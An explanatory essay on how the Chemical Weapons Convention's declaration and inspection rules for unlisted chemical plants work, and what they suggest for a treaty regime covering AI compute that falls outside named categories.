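# A catch-all regime for unlisted AI compute, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for other chemical production facilities

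## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals, and what AI compute is

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and has international inspectors check that the chemical industry does not make them. It has been in force since 29 April 1997. The inspectors work mainly from three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They also visit plants whose products are unlisted, because the equipment there may be able to make something more dangerous.

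A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence would face a similar problem with computing hardware. Governments could list the kinds of computing site that worry them most, but a lot of unlisted capacity could still do the same work. The CWC's rules for unlisted plants are one working precedent for covering what a list leaves out, and export controls based on the buyer's intended use are another.

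### What the treaty bans

Under Article I of the OPCW's consolidated text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so, and must destroy any it has. The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, runs the inspections. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the ban forbids retaliation in kind and covers civil wars and domestic conflicts, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not cover.

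Deciding what counts as a chemical weapon is hard because ordinary industry makes poisons in bulk. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, no matter who makes it or how. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, though the treaty does not use the phrase. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control.

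A holder must satisfy both halves of the rule, on intent and on type and quantity. If stated intent were enough, a government could keep a thousand tonnes of nerve agent and claim it was for medical research. The type of chemical must also suit the purpose. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the example of police, who may use some toxic chemicals but could not use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners. Because the rule names no chemicals, it also applies to agents not yet invented. The site describes that reach as the purpose of the broad wording, but predicts that most governments will look mainly at the schedules when deciding what counts as a weapon.

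### Three schedules and a fourth group

No inspectorate could check the intentions behind every tank of toxic chemicals in the world, so the Convention's schedules narrow the job by listing chemicals for routine checking. The schedules do not define chemical weapons, as the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, states. Each schedule has one part for toxic chemicals and one for precursors, and many entries cover a whole family of related molecules.

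Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history or a high potential as weapons and little or no peaceful use. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* names the nerve agent sarin in its first entry. A member state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective work, and never more than one tonne in total. It normally makes them at a single small site, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. The OPCW inspects that site and monitors it with instruments. But a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to report and receives no routine inspections.

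Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. Manufacturers use it for water-based inks, dyes and plastics, and it is a precursor of sulfur mustard, a blister agent. The treaty does not limit how much a company may make. A government must report any site that produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year, and a site above ten tonnes is open to inspection. Some Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds, down to one kilogram for reporting. Trade in any Schedule 2 chemical is lawful only between member states.

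Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose some risk but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. One is phosgene, a choking agent that is also a raw material for foams, coatings, plastics and medicines. Reporting begins at 30 tonnes a year and inspection at 200 tonnes. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses sulfur mustard to show how the schedules relate. The weapon itself is in Schedule 1, thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, and thionyl chloride, a bulk chemical also used to make the weapon, is in Schedule 3. Roughly, the rules are lighter for chemicals that are further from a finished weapon and used in larger quantities.

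Most of what the chemical industry makes is on none of the three lists, but the treaty also covers a fourth group, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). These are plant sites that make more than a set amount, generally 200 tonnes a year, of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, which are, roughly speaking, distinct carbon compounds identifiable by name, structure or registry number. The treaty covers such a plant because of what its equipment could make, even if it never handles anything toxic. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, describes OCPFs as plants that may be capable of making materials related to chemical weapons.

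The ban therefore covers some chemicals that are not routinely inspected, and routine inspections cover some lawful production. A foam maker may lawfully hold phosgene, though inspectors may visit its plant, but the same phosgene in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. So is a newly invented poison that a government stockpiles for war, even though it is on no schedule and not subject to routine inspection. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility is as broad as the ban. It covers equipment for making Schedule 1 chemicals or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year.

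### Declarations and routine inspections

The rules for industry come from Article VI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* reproduces in full. Article VI gives member states the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, each state must ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction uses them for anything else, report on the relevant chemicals and plants every year, and let inspectors in. The inspectors must avoid undue intrusion into lawful business and protect confidential information.

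Companies report their figures to their government, which files a national declaration with the OPCW. For scheduled chemicals, governments file twice a year, once on the past year's activity and once on what sites expect to do in the next. The past-year declaration is due within 90 days of the year's end. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain filed its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, and on 20 August 2025 it filed what its Schedule 1 facilities expected to do in 2026.

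Inspectors then compare the declaration with the site. At a Schedule 2 plant, they check that the reported quantities are right, that nobody has diverted the chemical to a weapon, and that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last up to 96 hours. A Schedule 3 inspection is lighter, with 120 hours' notice and at most 24 hours on site, and aims in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present.

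The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, governs the OPCW. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises between its sessions, and the Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) gives the number of member states as 193. As of September 2025, the OPCW counted four states outside it, namely Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan, and Israel, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. Between 1997 and August 2025, the Secretariat carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. By then the possessor states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that they had declared.

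Routine inspections start from what a government has declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that everything Syria had declared was destroyed. The OPCW was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete, and it later identified Syrian armed forces as the users of chemical weapons in several attacks after the country had joined. For suspected cheating, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested. One member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

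### What AI compute is

In AI, "compute" means the capacity to do arithmetic. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the computation needed to build or use one consists of multiplying tables of numbers.

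A single accelerator is too small for the largest jobs, so operators join thousands of them through a fast network into a cluster. The chips training a large model must constantly exchange partial results, so ten thousand accelerators in ten thousand separate offices would be far worse at training it than the same ten thousand in one building.

Operations per second measures how fast a chip or cluster can work, while total operations measures how much arithmetic a job takes. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. If a training run needs 10²⁵ operations, and the chips sustain 40 per cent of their top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data, ten thousand H100s would finish in about 29 days. A hundred thousand would need under three days, and one thousand would need more than nine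 months. A limit on speed and a limit on total operations therefore apply to different sites, because a small cluster can reach a large total by running for longer.

The CWC also distinguishes a rate from a total. Article II defines production capacity as the amount a plant could make in a year, while the reporting thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 are based on the tonnes a site has made or handled, or expects to. Newcomers seldom confuse the two for chemicals, because a tonne is a familiar unit. For compute, a number of "operations" means little until the reader knows whether it is a rate or a total.

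Training sets a model's parameters, usually in long jobs on a tightly connected cluster. Inference, or running the finished model, consists of many small jobs, one for each question or task from a user, and these can go to machines with slower links between them. Many accelerators do both, and an operator can switch a cluster from one to the other by changing the software. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to, because developers now do part of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and adjusting it according to the results. Much of the computation in this kind of training consists of running the model.

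Because chips differ in speed and new ones appear every year, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The usual method divides a chip's operations per second by those of an H100 at the same precision, so 4,000 chips with half the speed of an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rather crude because it leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Two sites with the same rating may therefore differ a good deal in the work they can do. A chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory can run a trained model better than its rating suggests.

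### Why a treaty might watch compute

The case for controlling compute by treaty rests largely on its physical properties. Training the most capable models takes very large amounts of it. Anyone can copy software, data and a finished model over a network, but accelerators are physical objects that a government can count. Only a handful of companies design them, and even fewer can manufacture them. A large cluster also draws enough electricity to be hard to hide.

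In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari build on these features. They propose a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. Continuous monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports and cloud services would come first, and on-site inspections would follow up anomalies. Their evidence is a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, in which multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international body about 47 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for bilateral ones. These figures show what negotiators chose but do not measure how well the inspectors did. They also set aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to such a treaty.

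They name three points at which the comparison with arms control falls short: dual use, the difficulty of hiring and keeping inspectors whom AI companies would pay far more, and the speed at which AI changes. Dual use bears most directly on what a treaty should cover. They write that sarin has no civilian use, while a GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They are right about clusters, since most of the world's accelerator capacity does commercial work such as ranking search results, choosing advertisements, translating, detecting fraud, answering customers and looking for new drugs. But sarin is the extreme case within the CWC. Phosgene is closer to an accelerator, and an OCPF, a plant that the treaty covers although its output is ordinary and lawful, is closer still.

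Even under the better comparison, chemical plants and computing sites differ in what inspectors can test. At a chemical plant, they can test a sample for the chemicals on the schedules. At a computing site, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the question is whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present, and there is no agreed test for that.

Suppose governments conclude a treaty on AI that names certain categories, such as training clusters above a given size or particular models of chip. Some large sites will fit none of them, such as a cluster slightly below the size limit, one built to run models rather than train them, or one full of accelerators that went on sale after the negotiations ended. Unlisted compute is capacity that could support large-scale AI work but falls outside every category the treaty names. Should governments monitor it under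 the treaty, and if so, how?

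## Why a list of named items is not enough

The argument for monitoring unlisted capacity is older than AI. Those who negotiated the CWC faced it in roughly this form:

1. A list names only what its drafters know about.
2. Makers can design something that does the same job and is not on the list.
3. A plant that makes harmless products can switch to banned ones.
4. So inspectors should watch some plants because of what they could make, whatever they make now.

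Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, and the history of chemical weapons offers some evidence on each. Step 4 is a policy conclusion, and people who accept all three claims can still reject it as too costly.

### What the drafters left out

According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), the drafters chose the scheduled chemicals by toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial usefulness. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007) reports that the negotiators admitted to Schedule 1 only agents and precursors with a known past as weapons, so most of the agents on it were more than 20 years old when the treaty took effect. The gaps it lists include chemicals designed to get through gas masks, incapacitating drugs such as the anaesthetic fentanyl, many natural toxins, and most of the Novichoks, a family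 of nerve agents that Soviet military scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

On 4 March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. According to the Arms Control Law blog post *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018), the agent was on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, and specialists believe the Novichok family has more than 100 members.

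It was still illegal, because under the general purpose criterion a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, and assassination is not one. According to Arms Control Law, Russia held that states need declare only toxic chemicals "produced" for use in warfare, a reading that puts the schedules at the centre of the ban. The drafting history does not support this. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, already defined a toxic chemical by its effects in its *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). A note in brackets explained that the schedules list the chemicals identified for verification.

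The agent's absence from the schedules mattered to the inspectors because no company or laboratory had to report making it under the rules for scheduled chemicals. The OPCW's experts travelled to Britain to give technical help with an unscheduled chemical.

In November 2019 the member states agreed on the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect 22 years earlier. They added four entries to Schedule 1, three for Novichok-type agents and one for a group of toxic carbamates. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one of the two proposals, and Russia made the other. The change applied from June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack.

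The Novichok case partly supports the claim that a list names only what its drafters know. The Soviet Union took part in the negotiations while its own scientists were developing Novichoks, so one of the drafting governments knew about them and kept them secret. Other governments were also reluctant to list new agents. Thränert and Tucker found little interest in updating the schedules in 2007, because listing a new agent would advertise it to terrorists, the procedure was slow, and some states might use the occasion to remove other chemicals. The worry about advertising was much weaker after the Salisbury poisoning.

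Drafters also leave out well-known dangers that are too widely used to list. German forces released 168 tonnes of chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and insurgents in Iraq put tanks of it in truck bombs in 2007. Chlorine is on no schedule because water treatment and much of the chemical industry depend on it, so a rule requiring inspections wherever it was present would have sent inspectors almost everywhere. The treaty's category for unlisted plants does not cover chlorine either, because it is limited to carbon compounds.

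### Designing around the list

The Novichoks are weaker evidence that makers design around lists, because Soviet scientists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, before the schedules were finished. In June 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) still listed the placement of some chemicals as an open question. At most, the scientists could have guessed what a future treaty would list.

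Chemistry also limits how easily a state can get around the schedules. Many entries cover whole families of chemicals, so a small change to a known molecule often leaves it on the list. Many poisons fall outside those families, but Thränert and Tucker point out that only a small fraction of highly toxic chemicals would work as weapons. A usable agent has to be stable, persist long enough to do harm, spread well, and be cheap to make in bulk. The Soviet Union developed new agents that met these requirements, but it had a large military programme. For a state with fewer chemists, copying sarin would probably be easier than inventing a substitute.

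### Plants that can switch

Chemical agents do not require the large, specialised and expensive industry that nuclear weapons do. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by a research agency of the US Congress, a country can make them with generally available commercial equipment.

Batch plants are much easier to switch between products than continuous plants. A continuous plant, the usual kind for bulk chemicals, takes in raw material and produces the chemical without stopping. In a batch plant, workers load the reactor, run the reaction, empty it, and may make something quite different the following week. Makers of drugs, pesticides and other specialities use batch plants or hire smaller firms that have them. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 230 of these custom producers in the United States, generally with fewer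 than 100 employees, and more than 2,000 batch facilities when it included those of large companies.

By July 2007, 78 states had declared 4,767 OCPFs, the treaty's category for unlisted plants. Thränert and Tucker estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of these, or roughly 480 to 715 sites, were flexible, multipurpose batch plants. They think the owners could easily convert these plants to make scheduled chemicals. Conversion may be a little harder than that, since an owner would still have to protect workers from the product and obtain precursors, many of which are themselves on the schedules. But the owner would already have the reactors and staff used to changing processes.

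The claim that harmless plants can switch is much weaker for the other 85 to 90 per cent of sites. Thränert and Tucker complain that inspectors had wasted many visits on plants making harmless products such as urea and methanol. The declarations did not show which plants belonged to the minority that could switch.

### How the negotiators settled the question

The Geneva talks sped up in 1980, and in 1984 the negotiators agreed on the structure of a joint draft, the "rolling text", which they then revised for years. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) describes the draft as it stood at the end of 1989. Its account of the checks on peaceful industry has a section for each of the three schedules but no separate section for plants outside them.

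The push for wider coverage came partly from the chemical companies. In June 1991 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity, joined its foreign counterparts in proposing to the negotiators that every plant capable of making chemical agents or their precursors be open to random inspection. One reason was that most of the plants making the scheduled dual-use chemicals were in Western countries, so a regime confined to the schedules would have sent most of the inspectors there. A wider regime would spread visits more evenly and make a visit to any single plant unlikely. It would also make it riskier for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their business secrets.

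Governments narrowed the proposal. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the US government liked the idea at first, then grew concerned about secret military sites that made or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. Its negotiators worked to narrow the definition so that routine inspectors would not visit those sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule, to spare their young chemical industries. The final text went well beyond the schedules, but not as far as the companies had asked.

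A year later, negotiators still had not settled the scope of the industry checks. The chairman of the Conference on Disarmament's negotiating committee called it the most difficult question in that part of the treaty. He gave three slogans for the extreme positions: "deep and narrow" (close inspection of few plants), "broad and shallow" (light checks on many), and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". He concluded that negotiators might never find a definite answer in advance to questions that only practice would settle, and that it would be a mistake to fall back on the least that everyone could accept.

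So he proposed that governments report widely on unlisted plants but admit inspectors only on limited terms. Each government would list, with some basic data, every plant site that had made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in the past year. It would also list any site with a plant that had made more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons. To balance this, inspections would concentrate on plants working with those three elements, and inspectors would have only limited access. The rules for unlisted plants came after those for the three schedules in the text, and their inspections would also start later, in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, unless the member states decided otherwise in the third.

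The companies had proposed testing whether a plant could make a weapon, but the chairman's triggers were based on how many tonnes of ordinary chemicals it had made. A company can read tonnage from its books, while its engineers and a foreign inspector might disagree about capability. But tonnage is a poor stand-in for capability. A urea works far above the limit has to report, while a small batch plant that makes 150 tonnes a year of assorted products, none of them containing the three elements, does not, even though it may be easier to convert to weapons production.

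The chairman also had trade in mind. Some governments wanted export controls on chemicals between member states to end once the treaty was in force, while others insisted on their right to keep them. He hoped that confidence from the industry checks would gradually ease the dispute, and he argued that a narrow scope might undermine the process. The wide reporting duty was therefore partly a concession to states that wanted freer trade, so its breadth is not good evidence of how many plants the negotiators thought dangerous.

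### Objections to watching capability

The burden on companies was one worry. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to add only marginally to the paperwork of large firms, which already reported to many regulators. At one chemical company with some 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time on such work. Small firms would feel the treaty more, especially batch producers, which have few staff and change their processes often. Batch plants are also the ones that matter most for monitoring capability. Many small firms didn't know that the treaty applied to them. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on it in early 1993, 110 came.

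The short form for unlisted plants largely answers this objection. A company gives its name, the site's location and its main activities, and need not say which chemicals it makes. Member states also declared fewer sites than expected. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a preliminary estimate that at least 10,000 American plants would be above the reporting threshold, but by 2007 all member states together had declared fewer than 5,000 sites. The comparison is loose, because one site can contain several plants and large countries such as China had not yet found all of their plants.

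The companies worried more about trade secrets, because inspection teams would include nationals of rival countries, who might be tempted to look for them. The study concluded that companies could manage the risk by covering sensitive equipment and preparing for visits, and that inspections might add only marginally to existing industrial espionage. That seems right for unlisted plants, where inspectors have limited access and at most 24 hours.

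The less a company has to reveal, the less the OPCW knows about where to send inspectors, which strengthens the complaint that a wide category spreads attention too thin. According to Thränert and Tucker, inspectors had visited 404 of the 4,767 declared OCPFs by July 2007, or about 8 per cent, against roughly half of the Schedule 2 sites. In 2005 the OPCW spent 2,651 inspector-days on industry and 15,519 on watching states destroy old weapons. Time spent inspecting a methanol plant is unavailable for other work. The short form does not supply the information needed to choose sites by risk, which is the usual reply to this complaint and what the OPCW's scientific advisers recommended.

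### A ban and a duty to report

The general purpose criterion already bans every poison meant as a weapon, so a critic could call the whole category unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a fair test of that view, because it also bans weapons by purpose but has no formal system for checking that states comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty provided no inspectors, though they might have missed much of the programme anyway.

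The CWC has two catch-all rules, a prohibition and a duty to declare plant sites. The prohibition, known as the general purpose criterion, covers any toxic chemical in any quantity and depends on what the holder intends. States must also declare any chemical weapons they have, scheduled or not, but a government with a secret programme would expose it by doing so. The duty to declare other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) covers plant sites above a certain output regardless of intent, so an honest government has little reason to evade it. If a government leaves a large plant off its list, others can show a breach without proving intent.

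The Salisbury attack supports the case for the prohibition. The duty to declare would not have helped prevent it, since a few grams of nerve agent made in a laboratory fall far below the 30-tonne threshold. The case for that duty rests on the multipurpose batch plants.

### What carries over to compute

A list of named items would go out of date faster for compute than for chemicals. Sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1992, and the CWC's members did not change the schedules for 22 years. A treaty that named particular chips, or set a size limit based on them, would be out of date within a few years. Secrecy is probably a smaller problem, because chip makers publish the specifications of what they sell, although companies that design chips for their own data centres may disclose less.

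A list of AI chips is also easier to design around than a list of chemicals. A chip designer can lower whichever specification the rule limits and keep most of the useful performance, while a chemist who avoids the listed families has to find another molecule that works as a weapon. Nvidia has already sold chips redesigned to fall below American export thresholds.

The claim about switching is also true of compute, but it is less helpful there. If nearly every large cluster can switch between training and inference, capability mostly reflects size, whereas among chemical plants it identifies a risky minority, the batch plants. Operators could easily report size, but this would give inspectors little help in deciding which large sites to visit.

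The comparison with chemical weapons is most doubtful when it comes to what is banned. Chemical inspectors look for signs of what the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits. For AI, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observed, there is no agreed test for a dangerous capability, and governments have not agreed on a general prohibition that a duty to report could support. Without such a prohibition, declarations of unlisted compute would show where the capacity is but not what would count as misuse. They could still serve the narrower purpose of checking that nobody has split up or relabelled a cluster to keep it out of the categories that an AI treaty does name.

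## Which unlisted chemical plants must be declared, and what inspectors may do there

The final treaty kept the two tonnage triggers that the chairman of the negotiating committee had proposed. They are in Part IX of the Verification Annex, which holds the detailed rules on reporting and inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces Part IX in full. Part IX has only 26 short paragraphs, but a company has to work through many definitions and a lot of counting to find out whether it must report.

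### Which sites a government must list

A site goes on the government's list if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) in total in the previous calendar year, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single DOC containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (a PSF chemical, after the elements' symbols). Sites that made only explosives or hydrocarbons (compounds of just carbon and hydrogen, like the main ingredients of petrol) are exempt.

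Almost any carbon compound can be a discrete organic chemical (DOC), since the treaty's definition leaves out only carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. Acetone and methanol are DOCs. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for governments, so is sodium cyanide, which chemists usually call inorganic. In May 1997, the member states agreed to leave out polymers, the long chain molecules in plastics. Monomers, the small molecules that link to form polymers, still count. A plastics works that makes its own monomers may therefore have to report even if everything it sells is exempt.

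Only production "by synthesis", meaning by chemical reaction, counts. A company that buys a pesticide's active ingredient and mixes it for sale has produced nothing under this rule. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), a plant that makes ethanol from ethene, a gas obtained from oil, must count it, but a plant that makes it by fermentation need not. Part IX does not mention biological processes, and both the British and the American governments have chosen to exclude them.

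Whether a site reaches 200 tonnes can depend on how production is divided among its plants. Suppose a company makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and turns it into 130 tonnes of a final product, and both are DOCs. If one plant does both steps, only the final 130 tonnes count, but if two plants on the site each do one step, both amounts count, for a total of 250 tonnes.

A plant site is a group of plants in one place under one operational control. Two companies that each make 150 tonnes inside the same fence therefore run two separate sites, and neither has to report on the basis of its 150 tonnes. A rule for computing sites would have the same problem wherever several companies rent space in one data centre.

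National rules also differ in some details. The US rules, set out in *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, exempt the products of crude-oil refining and chemicals that are ingredients of food. Part IX has no exemption for either. American companies may treat a molecule with two repeating units as a polymer, while the OPCW recommends a minimum of three. The treaty has no exemption for DOCs in weak mixtures, but the British notes use a threshold of 5 per cent. These differences are unlikely to hide a weapons plant, but they mean that two similar factories in different countries may not both be declared.

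### Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine

The lower threshold for PSF chemicals exists because the best-known chemical weapons contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* lists sarin as a phosphonofluoridate, which contains phosphorus and fluorine, and VX as a phosphonothiolate, which contains phosphorus and sulfur. In both of these nerve agents, the phosphorus atom bonds to an enzyme that the body needs to switch off nerve signals, and the fluorine in sarin or the sulfur group in VX breaks away as the bond forms. Sulfur mustard, a blister agent, has sulfur at its centre.

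A plant that already makes PSF chemicals is closer to such weapons in two ways. It may have suitable materials on hand, because some PSF compounds are inputs for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. India's NACWC gives this as its reason for treating these plants as more important. Its staff may also know the reactions. *Convergence of Science Between International Treaties and Agreements* (2023), a United Kingdom paper for a conference reviewing the treaty, points out that some nerve agents grew out of research on phosphorus pesticides. One such pesticide, amiton, is in Schedule 2. Another, fonofos, would have fallen in Schedule 2 if the negotiators had not exempted it by name, so a plant that made it would come under Part IX as a maker of a PSF chemical.

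The three elements are still a crude marker. Sodium xylenesulfonate, an ingredient of liquid detergents, is a PSF chemical because it contains sulfur, and tetrafluoroethylene, the raw material for non-stick coatings, is one because it contains fluorine. Some dangerous chemicals contain none of the three elements. The nitrogen mustard HN2, a Schedule 1 blister agent, contains only carbon, hydrogen, chlorine and nitrogen. Another example is medetomidine, a sedative that can act as an incapacitating agent. Its production may grow, according to the British paper, because manufacturers have begun adding it to paints that keep barnacles off ships. A plant that made 100 tonnes of it a year and no other DOC would not have to report.

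The negotiators could also have included chlorine, nitrogen and arsenic, which an OPCW guide lists among the atoms most often found in scheduled chemicals. But chlorine and nitrogen are in so many drugs, dyes and plastics that adding them would have applied the 30-tonne threshold to much of the ordinary chemical industry.

The 30-tonne threshold applies to each chemical separately, so a batch plant that made 28 tonnes each of seven phosphorus pesticides, 196 tonnes in all, would have reported nothing. This is a serious weakness, since batch plants are the easiest to convert.

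The 200-tonne threshold also covers methanol plants, which are among the largest sites that governments declare. Thränert and Tucker thought inspecting them wasted inspectors' time. The United Kingdom expects their number to grow as companies build plants that make methanol from captured carbon dioxide. It cited one in Iceland that makes about 4,600 tonnes a year and three planned elsewhere, at 100,000 tonnes each. It judged the weapons risk from such plants negligible, and the burden of declaring and inspecting them at odds with the aims of both the CWC and the Paris climate agreement.

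### What the list contains

For each site, the government reports the name, the owner or operator, the exact location, the main activities and roughly how many plants make DOCs. It gives the site's total DOC output only as a range: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. If the site has PSF plants, the government also reports how many there are and gives each plant's output of PSF chemicals as one of four ranges: under 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes.

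Governments describe a site's main activities by code. The British notes have 20 codes, such as 591 for pesticides and 541 for medicines and their active ingredients. When several codes could fit a chemical, the company uses the one that comes first in a fixed order, which starts with pesticides and ends with 516, "other organic chemicals". Methanol, urea and a few other bulk products share code 519, so a reader of the list can rule out many of the large, harmless plants. The OPCW's current instructions are to choose the code for whatever makes the site declarable. Before that, companies described their end products, which could hide the fact that a site had nothing to declare.

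The government need not name the chemicals or say how poisonous they are. It also does not report whether a plant runs in batches or continuously, what its reactors are made of, how much it could make at full capacity, or what it plans to make next year. It reports output only in wide ranges, so a site that made 12,000 tonnes falls in the same range as one that made a million.

The list is also always somewhat out of date. Governments must update it within 90 days of the end of each year, so a plant that starts making a declarable chemical in January 2025 may not appear until the end of March 2026. If a government sends no update for a site, the OPCW assumes the site is still producing at the last reported level. Some national authorities used to leave closed sites out of their updates, thinking this removed them from the list, and inspectors went to plants with nothing left to inspect. Since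 2008 the OPCW has encouraged governments to replace the whole list every year, and they now do so for about 99 per cent of sites.

Any member state can ask the OPCW for the lists that other governments have submitted. This is probably as useful as some of the inspections, because a government with its own intelligence on a foreign factory can check whether the factory is listed.

### Which listed sites are open to inspection

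Inspectors may visit a site listed for producing more than 200 tonnes of DOCs in total. They may visit a site listed for PSF chemicals only if at least one of its PSF plants made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical.

The 200-tonne rule for PSF plants adds no sites. PSF chemicals are DOCs, and the OPCW tells governments to include them in the site's total, so any site with a PSF plant above 200 tonnes also has a DOC total above 200 tonnes. The American regulation omits the PSF rule and opens a site to inspection when its total DOC output is above 200 tonnes.

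A site listed only because of the 30-tonne trigger can therefore never be inspected under Part IX, since its total output is at most 200 tonnes. Above that, the government would have had to list it anyway. The lower threshold for the more worrying chemicals gives the OPCW the site's name and address, but no right to visit. Inspectors could enter only through a challenge inspection demanded by another member.

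### How many visits a state can receive

No site may receive more than two inspections a year under Part IX. Each state also has a limit per calendar year, which covers its Schedule 3 sites and its OCPFs together. The limit is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the sites the state has declared in those two groups, up to a maximum of 20. Every 20 additional sites therefore allow one more inspection, until the limit reaches its maximum at 340 sites.

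| Schedule 3 and OCPF sites declared | 3 plus 5 per cent | Most visits allowed in a year | Largest share of sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

The chance that any one site is visited falls as a country's industry grows. In a country with 20 sites, the OPCW could visit every one within five years. With 1,000 sites it would need 50 years, even if it used its full allowance and never revisited a site. A large chemical industry would make it easier for a government to hide a weapons plant among ordinary factories. Chemical companies had wanted visits to any single plant to be unlikely, and the cap guarantees this in the largest producing countries.

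Schedule 3 inspections use up part of the allowance. If a state with 400 sites has already received six of them in a year, it can receive at most 14 inspections at OCPFs. Schedule 2 and challenge inspections do not count towards the allowance. The actual number of visits may be lower, depending on the OPCW's budget. The OPCW picks the sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site.

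### What happens during a visit

The general aim of an inspection is to check that the site's activities match its declaration. The particular aim is to check that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, is not making them. Inspectors therefore look mainly for listed chemicals, even though the treaty covers these plants because their products are unlisted. The particular aim does not include finding unlisted nerve agents, which the Novichoks were until 2020.

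The OPCW must notify the government at least 120 hours before the team reaches the site. In those five days, an operator could move drums and wash out a reactor, though washing may leave traces. Replacing the reactors would take far longer, so the team can still see what sort of plant it is.

According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms expecting inspectors, a team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it plans to take samples. Officials escort the team throughout. The company first briefs the inspectors, who arrive knowing little or nothing about the site's processes. The OPCW recommends that the briefing cover the types of reaction, the equipment's materials, whether each plant runs in batches or continuously, and whether it makes one product or many. These facts would have helped the OPCW choose which sites to inspect.

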